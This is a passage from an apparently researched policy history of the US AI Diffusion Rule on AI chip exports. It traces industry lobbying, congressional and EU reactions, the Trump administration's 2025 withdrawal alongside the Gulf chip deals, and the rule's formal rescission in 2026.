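Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, publicly criticised the rule on 27 February, six weeks after Nvidia did. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) supports keeping what Smith called the qualitative provisions, which required secure data centres, protection against diversion and limits on what adversaries could do with AI services. Smith also wanted more money for the Commerce Department so that it could approve applications faster and enforce the rules against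 smuggling. He wanted to eliminate the caps and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier.

Smith complained that the caps undermined customers' confidence that Microsoft could add capacity. He expected a government or bank planning to run on Microsoft's cloud for a decade to look for another supplier if that capacity depended on a quota set in Washington, and he thought the only realistic alternative was Chinese.

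Smith's own figures suggest that the limits would not have constrained Microsoft much at first. He had just been in Warsaw with Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's data centres. That was less than 1 per cent of the $80 billion Microsoft was spending on AI infrastructure that year, and the rule would have allowed 7 per cent of the company's chips to go to Poland. More than half of the spending was in the United States, where the rule required Microsoft to keep at least half of its chips. Spending is only a rough guide to how many chips each country would get, but it seems likely that Smith's real concern was how the rule looked to customers.

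Like Nvidia, Smith deliberately wrote to appeal to the new administration. He praised Vice President Vance's recent speech in Paris, mentioned the trade deficit, and pointed out that workers in Indiana were making generators for the Polish data centres. But he asked Trump to change the rule rather than scrap it. His version would have helped Nvidia by ending the caps, while keeping standards that a big American cloud company could meet more easily than a small operator in Warsaw or Jakarta.

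Amazon, Google and Meta were less visible but opposed the draft at least through ITI, a trade group. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened.

### Committees on both sides before publication

Members of both parties in Congress objected to the draft. On 19 December, the day of Oracle's first post, the two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Ted Cruz, wrote to the administration to oppose it. According to Grant's summary in *Cantwell, Cruz*, their letter asked officials to slow down and let the affected companies comment, and warned that Huawei would meet the demand if American companies could not.

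The leaders of the House committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, encouraged Raimondo in a letter of 2 January to go ahead with the rule. They argued that China was getting around the controls in many countries and that the United States needed a global response. They accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how complicated the rule was.

They also wanted the rule to be stricter. They wrote that a country hosting a Chinese military base should get no advanced American chips, and that a country with Huawei cloud infrastructure should face limits on access to the weights of powerful closed models. They asked BIS to revise the rules more than once a year to keep up with smugglers' changing methods. They saw foreign demand for American chips as a chance to "pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit". Nvidia, by contrast, concluded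 from the same demand that America should sell as widely as possible before China could.

### The Republican letters of April 2025

In April, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter to withdraw the rule before its 15 May compliance date. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska led the letter, which Roger Wicker, Thom Tillis, Markwayne Mullin, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville also signed. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2025) includes the full text.

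Their argument was close to Nvidia's. They predicted that buyers in the middle tier would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology outside American control. They also doubted that the government could enforce such a complicated rule. They exaggerated badly when they wrote that only the 18 favoured countries would have access to American technology, since buyers in the middle tier could still purchase chips up to the caps or use the exception for small orders.

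But they wanted "an alternative" that would stop China from capturing the world market, and they said the existing restrictions on China were right. Ricketts repeated this on 7 May, when news of the withdrawal broke, welcoming the decision and saying he looked forward to working on a new rule (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025).

Two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick a similar letter on 30 April, the day Huang spoke at the Capitol. They asked him to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change its structure (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). They argued that lost foreign sales would leave American chip companies with less revenue to spend on developing new products, an argument that comes more naturally from a chip seller than from a cloud company.

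The letter also cites the regulation as "B.I.S. Rule 00636", an unusual shortened number that Nvidia had used in the lobbying disclosure Finkle signed five days earlier. Like Nvidia's annual report, the letter counts more than 150 countries in the middle tier, while most news reports gave 120. Nvidia had reported lobbying both houses of Congress on the rule, so its staff may have supplied some of the wording. This is only a guess, since the number was public and other lobbyists could have used it too.

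### What companies told the Senate on 8 May

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI competition the day after the news broke. It came too late to affect the decision, but it shows what large companies wanted next. Nvidia was not among the witnesses. Cruz said that he had opposed the rule for months, then summarised Nvidia's view as wanting American chips everywhere, "even in China", and asked each witness what should replace the rule:

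- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** was glad to see it go but expected some constraints. He wanted the United States to aim at "winning diffusion" instead of stopping it. The biggest data centres and the training of new models should stay in America, he said, while OpenAI and its partners built centres abroad to run finished models.
- **Lisa Su of AMD** was also happy about the withdrawal and agreed that national security required some restrictions. She asked for simple rules that would stay stable and would let allies use American technology while protecting it.
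- **Michael Intrator of CoreWeave** put national security first and complained mainly that industry had not had enough say in the rule.
- **Brad Smith of Microsoft** repeated his February proposal. Trusted providers that met security standards should be able to receive even the most advanced chips, with safeguards to keep out the Chinese military and to prevent uses such as designing biological weapons.

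Altman was glad to see the rule withdrawn, but his own answer was close to it. Both treated running models abroad more leniently than training them there. The main difference was that he would not have set a numerical limit on each country's computing power.

AMD's interests were the most like Nvidia's, because it sells competing chips and the caps would have applied equally to both companies' products. Su told the senators that if American technology was hard to get, countries that wanted AI would choose whatever was available. She also said she meant "allies" in the very broadest sense, which would presumably have moved many countries out of the middle tier. But she was more accommodating than Nvidia's executives had been. According to the summary in Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), she supported ending the rule but agreed that export controls were necessary.

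Cantwell also wanted American chips distributed broadly, but on conditions. She said Malaysia, for example, should get chips, and American cloud companies should get access to its market, if its government could certify that no chips were going on to China and the United States could verify this. She proposed that the five most technologically advanced democracies agree on common standards. She worried that Trump would trade the controls away. "Export controls are not a trade strategy," she told the hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

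On 31 July, after the rule had been withdrawn, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking the administration to keep parts of it. The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule* reports that they accepted the criticism that the rule was too complicated and burdensome. They wanted to keep the incentives for companies to hold most of their computing power for leading models in the United States, and strong safeguards on data centres abroad. Microsoft had asked for such safeguards in February, but it and Oracle both wanted to remove the incentives, which took the form of percentage limits.

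### How the rule split the European Union

Ten of the EU's 27 members, including Germany and France, were in the top tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the other 17: Austria, Luxembourg, Portugal, Greece, Cyprus, Malta and all eleven formerly communist members.

The rule's unequal treatment of EU countries was awkward because they trade as a single market. A German company can normally send servers to Austria as easily as within Germany, but under the rule it would have needed American permission to send more than a small number of advanced chips there. The headquarters test made things worse, because a Polish company's Berlin subsidiary would have faced limits that its German competitors did not. An analyst interviewed by Euronews (2025) called the choice of countries "baffling". She guessed that Washington had left out countries with less advanced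 AI industries, and thought this short-sighted, since Portugal might want big data centres in five years even if it didn't yet.

The European Commission responded on 13 January with *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two officials, responsible for technology and trade, said they were concerned about the restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that selling to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest, because the EU was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. They had already told Biden's officials this and looked forward to talking to Trump's.

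The commissioners' statement was mild. They did not threaten retaliation or repeat American companies' frequent prediction that Europe would buy Chinese chips. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European technology trade group, was a little sharper the next day and objected that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported a more practical worry among universities and AI developers, that the rule could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

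Members of the European Parliament debated the rule on 11 February in a format that did not allow for a resolution. Eight days later, Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the Commission, told a parliamentary committee that Washington had "simply not given us an explanation for their choice". He said the Commission was trying to negotiate, but the talks were on hold because American officials were waiting for a decision on AI policy. Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy* reports that some members were annoyed he did not know more.

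The European Commission tried to negotiate, but for at least the first month of Trump's term it had no counterpart in the administration. When the administration dropped the rule in May, a Commission spokesperson was pleased that it had recognised the harm to relations with dozens of countries, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*. European complaints had at least given the administration a more respectable reason for the decision than a company's lost sales.

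The security conditions returned that August, when the EU said in a joint trade statement with the US that it planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and would work to adopt security requirements in line with those of the US. In return, the US promised to "endeavor to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place", according to Export Compliance Daily's *USEU Trade Framework Includes Export Control Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025). The arrangement resembled the assurances that BIS had wanted from middle-tier governments, except that it covered the EU as a whole. The statement also covered chip exports alongside tariffs, as Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) describes, which is roughly what Cantwell had warned against.

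### Poland and the other middle-tier governments

Poland had more reason than most to be upset, because the draft had included it among the favoured countries and the final rule did not. The Polish government asked the Biden administration why and never got a clear answer, according to Brussels Report. Fortune (2025) noted that Poland and the Baltic states, all close American allies, could have raised their caps only by negotiating with Washington. Poland's complaint helped American opponents of the rule. Microsoft cited it prominently, asking how Trump could press Europe to buy more American goods while the rule limited what Poland could buy.

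Switzerland dropped off the list at the same time as Poland, but the Commission's protest did not cover it because it is not in the EU. Glueck asked sarcastically what the two countries had done to the Biden administration in two weeks. Smith named Switzerland first when he listed friends of the United States in the second tier.

Israel's case had the most political weight in Washington. In their letter, the seven Republican senators called Israel's exclusion from the top tier inexplicable and named no other middle-tier country. Glueck complained that the rule put Israel in the same category as Yemen. Both arguments relied on Israel's standing as an ally and did not address how well the country controlled exports, one of the tests BIS said it had used.

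India had the largest market in the middle tier and negotiated with Washington on a broader range of issues. Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi met on 13 February 2025 and promised in a joint statement to produce a plan by the end of the year for building large-scale American AI infrastructure in India. A cap of 50,000 H100s would have been hard to reconcile with that plan.

Singapore and Malaysia were in a weaker position to complain, because American officials suspected that chips were passing through both countries on the way to China. Singapore was prosecuting the $390 million server fraud case. In March, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's discussions with Washington were therefore as much about policing diversion as about quotas, and Cantwell's proposal in May would have made quotas conditional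 on that policing.

The Gulf states had needed licences since 2023 and already disliked that system, and the rule added caps to it. American opinion about them was unusually divided. Glueck pointed out that neither of the two government threat reports cited in the draft mentioned Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates in connection with AI, but Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had "serious concerns" about the Emirates' ties to China and about Microsoft's deal with the Emirati company G42. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had money to invest and wanted far more chips than the cap allowed. They negotiated directly with Trump, and both had agreements to announce when he visited in May.

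## How the Trump administration decided to drop the rule

Trump's officials began reviewing export controls as soon as he took office. At the end of April 2025 they were still discussing how to rewrite the AI Diffusion Rule, and some of their ideas were stricter than Biden's. Two weeks later, two days before the compliance date, they dropped it with no replacement ready. Trump was starting a tour of the Gulf, where his officials were negotiating chip sales too large for the rule to allow. Their motives are less clear than the sequence of events, because most of what the public knows about the internal arguments comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, Reuters and the New York Times.

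### The officials who inherited the rule

Trump ordered the review on 20 January in a memorandum on trade policy. The order did not mean he had decided to repeal the rule. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, welcomed the review and described its aim as eliminating loopholes.

Before Howard Lutnick became Commerce Secretary, Senator Cantwell asked him what he expected to happen to the rule. He replied that he was "not in a position to predict the outcome", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). Warren wrote that he had told senators he wanted clearer and more unequivocal controls, which could have meant a tougher rule or just a shorter one. At a conference in March, Lutnick said he wanted to include export controls in trade talks.

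Warren addressed her letter to Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer who had worked at the Commerce Department in Trump's first term and was now the nominee to oversee BIS. She asked him to strengthen the rule and keep its worldwide licence requirement. In May he ordered BIS not to enforce the rule.

Other officials wanted strict controls, at least on China. In February they met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss restricting the work of engineers from the chipmaking equipment companies Tokyo Electron and ASML, according to *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden’s chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025). Vice President Vance promised in Paris the same month that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States, which was also one of the main aims of Biden's rule.

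David Feith, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, wanted to go further. The Deep Dive's *Did Trump Family Get Crypto Profits*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, says his "America First" plan would have made the best chips harder to get for a year or more. According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, Trump dismissed Feith and five colleagues in early April after a 30-minute meeting with Laura Loomer, a conservative activist. Loomer later said her opposition to Feith had nothing to do with the chip negotiations. The administration dropped the rule five weeks after Feith's dismissal, and David Sacks took a central role in the Gulf talks.

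Sacks was a venture capitalist whom Trump had appointed in December 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He argued, much as Huang did, that China was catching up quickly and that the United States would win by signing up partner countries faster than China could. The White House counsel gave Sacks an ethics waiver on 31 March, noting that his AI holdings were less than 2 per cent of his portfolio and that he would finish selling them by the end of June.

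### What they were considering in April

On 29 April, 16 days before the compliance date, Reuters published the most detailed account of the options, Freifeld's *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*. Three sources said officials were considering replacing the tiers with a worldwide licence requirement and negotiating access with one government at a time. Wilbur Ross, Commerce Secretary in Trump's first term, confirmed on the record that "some voices" wanted to eliminate the tiers, but called the plan a work in progress.

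One source also told Freifeld that officials might cut the small-order exception from about 1,700 H100s to 500. Smugglers would then have needed 960 separate buyers, instead of about 280, to move 480,000 H100-equivalents a year. The cut would also have hurt universities and small companies that had planned to buy without a licence.

Nvidia could have ended up with a worse rule than the one it was attacking. Under Biden's version, buyers in Germany or Japan needed little more than a certificate. If a worldwide licence requirement had replaced the tiers, they might have had to wait for their governments to reach agreements with Washington. Officials had been promising for months to make the rule "stronger but simpler", and at this point they may have been as serious about strengthening it as about simplifying it.

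Abolishing the tiers also suited Trump's way of negotiating. The rule's uniform cap for about 150 countries would have left officials with only a few fixed things to offer each one. If Washington decided on every large shipment instead, they could offer chips in return for lower tariffs, investment or other concessions. One of Freifeld's sources linked the change to Trump's strategy of country-by-country trade deals.

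The Carnegie Endowment warned on 8 May that the Trump administration did not have the staff to negotiate dozens of agreements with individual governments alongside dozens of trade deals. Biden's officials had tried and failed to reach an agreement with just the Emirati government. Carnegie preferred to keep a version of the tiers. It also considered two more extreme options, hoarding nearly all advanced chips in the United States or repealing the rule without replacing it.

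Oracle's Ken Glueck told Freifeld that he expected big changes but did not know what the administration was planning. Oracle was one of the rule's loudest corporate opponents, but it apparently was not helping to write the replacement.

### The leak of 7 May

Eight days later, Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported that the administration would rescind the rule and would not enforce it from 15 May. Officials were drafting their own version, which would probably centre on direct negotiations with countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They also intended to restrict sales to Malaysia, Thailand and other countries through which chips had reached China. They had not decided what to do about the controls on model weights, and the repeal was "not yet final".

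A source told Axios that new guidance would follow within a few months, as either a regulation or an executive order. Reuters reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the plan on the record, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising "a much simpler rule". The spokesperson did not mention other countries' complaints.

Senator Cruz said at his committee's hearing on 8 May that Trump had confirmed he would rescind the rule, according to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*. Cruz's own explanation for the decision, quoted by MeriTalk, was that Biden's plan "would have handed over key markets to China".

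Officials acted in May because they had no replacement ready and would otherwise have had to start running Biden's system on the compliance date. They could have postponed that date by a few months and kept the caps as something to bargain with. They probably dropped the rule instead partly because of the Gulf negotiations. Axios reported that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were "lobbying hard" to get their restrictions loosened before the deadline, and Trump was due to visit both the following week.

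### The announcement of 13 May

Axios had expected an announcement on Thursday 8 May. It came the following Tuesday, the day Trump began his Gulf tour in Saudi Arabia. BIS gave two reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025):

- The rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements.
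- It would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

Nearly every company that opposed the rule had made the first complaint. The second had not been in the previous week's statement, and it matched what the European Commission, Poland and Microsoft had been saying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought diplomatic concerns had played an important role, partly because news of the Gulf negotiations came out the same day.

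BIS did not repeat Nvidia's main argument, that capped buyers would turn to Chinese chips, or its claim that the rule would do nothing for security. The agency's staff may not have believed these claims, or may not have wanted to advertise Huawei in a press release that also warned people against its products. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* said BIS seemed to have accepted the critics' case that the restrictions were too broad and would weaken American companies.

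Neither reason applies to every part of the rule. The controls on model weights had little to do with offending countries such as Poland, and Bloomberg had reported six days earlier that officials were still discussing those controls. Kessler nevertheless told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and he made no exception for the weights.

BIS wrote that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement "in the future", which was vaguer than the few months Axios's source had mentioned. Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS gave no date and did not say what the replacement would contain. Kessler offered only "a bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

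Lutnick was a little more specific on 4 June, when he told a Senate subcommittee that allies would be able to buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centres, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025). This sounds a lot like the universal validated end user (VEU) status in Biden's rule. Nvidia had told investors that this status would favour a few big cloud companies.

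The press release exists in more than one version. Baker McKenzie's response to the original and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), which also responded to the original, both said that the department had "initiated" a rescission. Akin added that BIS had published an updated release by 16 May. The current version is still dated 13 May but now says that the department "announced" a rescission. "Initiated" is arguably more accurate, because it implies that BIS had yet to finish the process, but neither word changed the legal position.

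BIS also softened its statement about Huawei. Its original release described guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but the current version only alerts companies to "the risks" of using Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's.

### The guidance on Huawei, diversion and Chinese customers

Along with the announcement, BIS issued three guidance documents, which Akin describes in detail. They were much less ambitious than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS mostly used them to tell companies how it interpreted existing rules.

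US regulations forbid people to deal in a controlled item if they know that someone broke export rules in making or supplying it. BIS said it would presume this applied to three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, reasoning that Huawei had probably designed them with American software, or had them made on equipment that depended on American technology, without permission. It said that buyers should ask the supplier, before using such a chip, to confirm the permissions for sending the design to the factory and for sending the finished chips back. BIS promised not to punish anyone who obtained a chip only to analyse it, for instance by taking it apart.

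This guidance weakened the case for dropping the caps. Nvidia had warned that a Malaysian company that couldn't get enough American chips would buy Huawei's, but BIS was now telling that company it might break US law if it did. The government could have issued the same warning and kept the caps. Dropping the caps and issuing the guidance was close to ideal for Nvidia, because it removed a limit on Nvidia's sales and made Huawei's chips legally risky.

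In its guidance on diversion, BIS listed warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on to China, and checks that sellers should make on new customers. It focused particularly on cloud companies outside a group of mostly allied countries. It also suggested assurances that sellers could ask for, and said that a customer's refusal to give them might be a warning sign. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a buyer placing a very large order to satisfy the US government, whereas the guidance left most of the vetting to the seller, who earns money if the sale goes through.

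Exporters might need a licence if they knew that a buyer in any country would use the chips to train AI models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The same applied to anyone transferring chips they already had, and to Americans who helped with the training. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on its Entity List for such work, even if they had broken no rule.

This last document dealt with remote access, but the licence requirement applied only if the company also knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data centre in Johor could therefore train a shopping assistant for a Chinese company without triggering the requirement. In its press release, BIS also warned about "inference", meaning the use of finished models, but Akin's account of the policy statement covers only training.

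The older controls stayed in place, including the licence requirement for more than 40 countries. The law firm Steptoe thought BIS intended to read those rules broadly and enforce them aggressively.

### The Gulf agreements

The Emirates had been lobbying Trump's officials for months. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, visited Washington in March to ask for easier access to Nvidia's chips. During his trip, the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Bloomberg Law reported that this promise "bent the conversation in the country's favor". Sacks then spent several days in the Emirates before Trump's tour and met Tahnoon there.

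*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported on 13 May that the United States and the UAE were discussing a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The next day, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2025) described this as a preliminary agreement that might run until 2030. For every data centre G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. A working group would later set the security requirements and define "advanced chip".

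Saudi Arabia's deals involved fewer chips. Trump announced $600 billion of Saudi commitments on 13 May, including purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV put the number of Nvidia and AMD chips in the tens of thousands.

That story, based on interviews with nearly a dozen people, is the best account of the argument inside the administration. Some senior officials thought it reckless to announce the deals before the security terms were legally binding. Others objected to sending so many chips anywhere outside the United States. An unnamed official quoted by Just Security worried that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the Emirates.

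Sacks's openness to Gulf proposals alarmed these officials. Saudi negotiators suggested that they might put American chips in buildings that contained Huawei equipment. The American delegation refused, but Sacks said afterwards that the team should at least evaluate the idea. He was also open to the Emirates hosting a TSMC chip factory. Neither proposal was in the agreements. Some colleagues thought Sacks had only wanted to assess the Huawei idea on technical grounds.

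Sacks thought diversion was easy to prevent. On stage in Riyadh, he said that someone could visit a data centre and "count the server racks". Such visits would work reasonably well for a giant, well-known campus, and Biden's rule would have required annual checks of VEUs for the same reason. They are less helpful against a smuggler whose front company has no data centre, and they do nothing to stop a Chinese company from renting the chips remotely.

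### Why the caps and the Emirati agreement could not both stand

Reporters said that the agreement would give G42 three to four times as much computing power as Biden's rule had allowed. That comparison makes the conflict look smaller than it was. Hawkins and colleagues put G42's share at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents over the life of the deal. Four times the country cap of 50,000 would have been only 200,000, so the reporters' sources must have been comparing G42's share with something else. The obvious candidate is the ceiling of 320,000 for a national VEU in 2027:

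1,000,000 ÷ 320,000 ≈ 3.1

1,500,000 ÷ 320,000 ≈ 4.7

To reach that ceiling, G42 would first have had to obtain VEU status, which included ending its reliance on Chinese equipment.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Country cap, doubled by an agreement with Washington | 100,000 |
| G42's ceiling in 2027, if it became a national VEU | 320,000 |
| G42's fifth of the draft agreement | 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 |
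| The whole draft agreement, at the same rate | 5,000,000 to 7,500,000 |

The American companies' share would have been an even bigger problem. They were to get 400,000 chips a year, or 1.2 million in three years. By CSIS's conversion, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips counts as about 3.8 H100s, so 1.2 million of them would be roughly 4.6 million H100-equivalents. That would have run into the 7 per cent limit for each country:

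4,600,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 66 million

The American companies would together have needed about 66 million H100-equivalents worldwide, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's entire output for 2026.

If BIS had kept the caps and written an exception for the Emirates, Poland and India would have wanted to know why a country whose links to China worried the Pentagon could have a hundred times their allowance. BIS would also have struggled to persuade any government to accept strict conditions for a doubled cap of 100,000 chips when the Emirates were getting millions.

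It is less clear that the Saudi deals conflicted with the rule. Twenty thousand GB300s are equivalent to about 77,000 H100s, over the basic cap but under the doubled one. A Saudi company with national VEU status could have bought more.

The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that scrapping the caps had made the Gulf imports possible. Exports to both countries still needed licences, though, and BIS did not authorise 35,000 GB300s for G42 until November 2025. That was far fewer chips than the draft had provided for in the first year, but they were equivalent to about 135,000 H100s, more than G42 could have held under Biden's rule at the end of 2025.

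### What officials and insiders said about the reason

The people most involved in the decision also had the most reason to make it look good. Those with less reason to do so were either less involved or anonymous.

| Who | Position in May 2025 | Explanation | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler and BIS | In charge of enforcing the rule | Burden on companies, harm to foreign relations | Very close, but defending the decision |
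| Sacks | White House adviser, leading the Gulf talks | The rule kept American technology from friends | Very close, but speaking to his Saudi hosts |
| Officials quoted anonymously by Bloomberg | Inside the administration, several opposed to the Gulf deals | Gulf investment pledges helped win the chip agreements | Close, but mostly talking about the Gulf |
| Cruz | Senator who said Trump had confirmed the plan to him | The rule would have given markets to China | One step away |
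| Feith | Out of government since early April | "Some good reasons", which he did not list | Close until five weeks before |

Sacks explained the decision at an investment forum in Riyadh on the day it was announced. He said the rule "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world", according to Maccioni, Saba and colleagues. He said the original policy was to keep chips from countries of concern and was never meant to apply to friends and allies. Later that week he wrote that if America rejected such countries, "we will drive them into China's arms", according to DW. This was Nvidia's argument, and Sacks had also been making it in private, so he probably believed it. It is less clear how far it persuaded his colleagues.

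Some of those colleagues believed the money mattered more. They said that investment offers from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, totaling $2.4 trillion, had helped make the chip deals possible. These officials felt they were losing the argument and may have wanted to make the winning side look bad. But Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) independently gave a similar account of who was winning, and described the business camp as pushing ahead with deals before there were clear policy guidelines.

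Feith (2026), who had wanted tighter limits, accepted in his Senate testimony a year later, *AI and the American Dream*, that there were good reasons to stop enforcing the rule. He objected that the administration had not formally replaced it. If even Feith thought the rule had serious faults, it might not have survived unchanged under any Trump official, whatever Nvidia or the Gulf states did.

Trump's own view is reported second-hand, by Cruz and Huang. Huang told investors that the president considered the rule counterproductive. No official publicly credited Nvidia, but officials would be unlikely to say they had changed a security policy at a company's request.

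Senate Banking Democrats have suggested a more damaging motive. Their *American National Security for Sale* lists the withdrawal among ten decisions that helped the Emirates after Emirati investors put money into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Citing press reports, it says Sheikh Tahnoon's side agreed to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million four days before the inauguration. In early May 2025, World Liberty announced that one of Tahnoon's investment firms would use $2 billion of World Liberty's digital currency. The White House agreed to the chip deal two weeks later, according to Business Standard's *A tale of two deals*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House has denied any connection between the investment and the chip approvals. World Liberty has also denied a connection.

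The payments gave the president's family a financial tie to the man asking for the chips, which is a serious conflict of interest whether or not it changed any decision. But the tie is a weak explanation for the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Democrats' report shows timing and a possible motive, but no evidence that anyone traded the rule for the money. It also says that withdrawing the rule let the Emirates receive three or four times as many chips, but the Reuters figure it quotes was for G42's share of the separate draft agreement. Republican senators, the European Commission and most of the American technology industry wanted the rule changed or withdrawn for reasons unconnected with World Liberty. The investment is more likely to have influenced the size of the Emirati deal, if it influenced anything.

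## From non-enforcement to formal rescission, May 2025 to November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule remained law for eighteen months after the announcement of May 2025, but nobody applied it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, but did not issue the regulation needed to rescind it until 19 November 2026. In the meantime, officials drafted new controls for South-East Asia and then for the whole world, and issued neither. The regulation rescinding the rule came a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, and BIS said that other departments had written it.

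### A rule in force that nobody enforced

Agencies routinely choose which violations to pursue because they don't have the staff to pursue them all. But promising to pursue no violations of a rule has almost the same effect as repealing it, without the steps that repeal requires. Senator Warren asked GAO, the audit office of Congress, whether Commerce had done this. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

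GAO found that Commerce's planned rescission was unfinished, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But Commerce's order not to enforce the rule was final and applied to every exporter. GAO concluded that the order was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO compared this with a 2024 case in which the Education Department gave student borrowers a year when missed payments would not count as defaults. Those borrowers still owed the money, and interest still accrued, but an exporter shipping H100s to Poland after May 2025 did not have to apply for a licence later. Commerce had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the order as an internal matter.

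GAO could not force Commerce to act. The Senate printed the decision in its record on 18 May (congress.wiki, 2026), which by Senate custom lets members use a fast procedure to overturn a rule. But a resolution to do so had little chance, because it would have needed either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. The government could therefore prosecute a violation from May 2025 until May 2030, more than a year into the next president's term. Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing in an item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. In principle, anyone who bought or serviced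 a chip knowing that it had been sold without a required licence could also have been breaking the law.

The practical risk was probably small, because a prosecutor would have had to explain why a company was wrong to rely on a Commerce Department press release. But a press release is much weaker protection than a change in the law, and the formal rescission did not automatically make earlier shipments legal.

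Exporters also did not know whether they could use the licence exceptions the rule had created. One exception let companies that make chips and servers receive controlled chips without a licence, which was useful in countries where the 2023 controls still required one. GAO listed the exceptions among the provisions that non-enforcement had suspended. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that it had been unclear whether some parts of the rule were still valid, particularly those that repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance.

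### The replacement that did not come

In May 2025 officials spoke of new guidance within a few months. The first sign of it came on 5 July, when w.media's *Malaysia, Thailand targeted for AI chip curbs over China concerns* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Commerce had drafted restrictions on chip shipments to just two countries, Malaysia and Thailand, with measures to ease the burden on companies with large operations there. Commerce did not issue the draft, and licence requirements for the two countries arrived 16 months later.

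In the government's spring 2025 list of upcoming regulations, which Chemical Facility Security News quotes, BIS said it would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework, so it already expected to keep some of the rule. On 30 January 2026, Commerce told GAO that it had not yet taken the steps needed to rescind and replace the rule.

Four weeks later, Commerce sent a draft to the White House for review. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions depended mainly on the size of the purchase:

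- The lowest tier covered up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware.
- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their own government to the US government.
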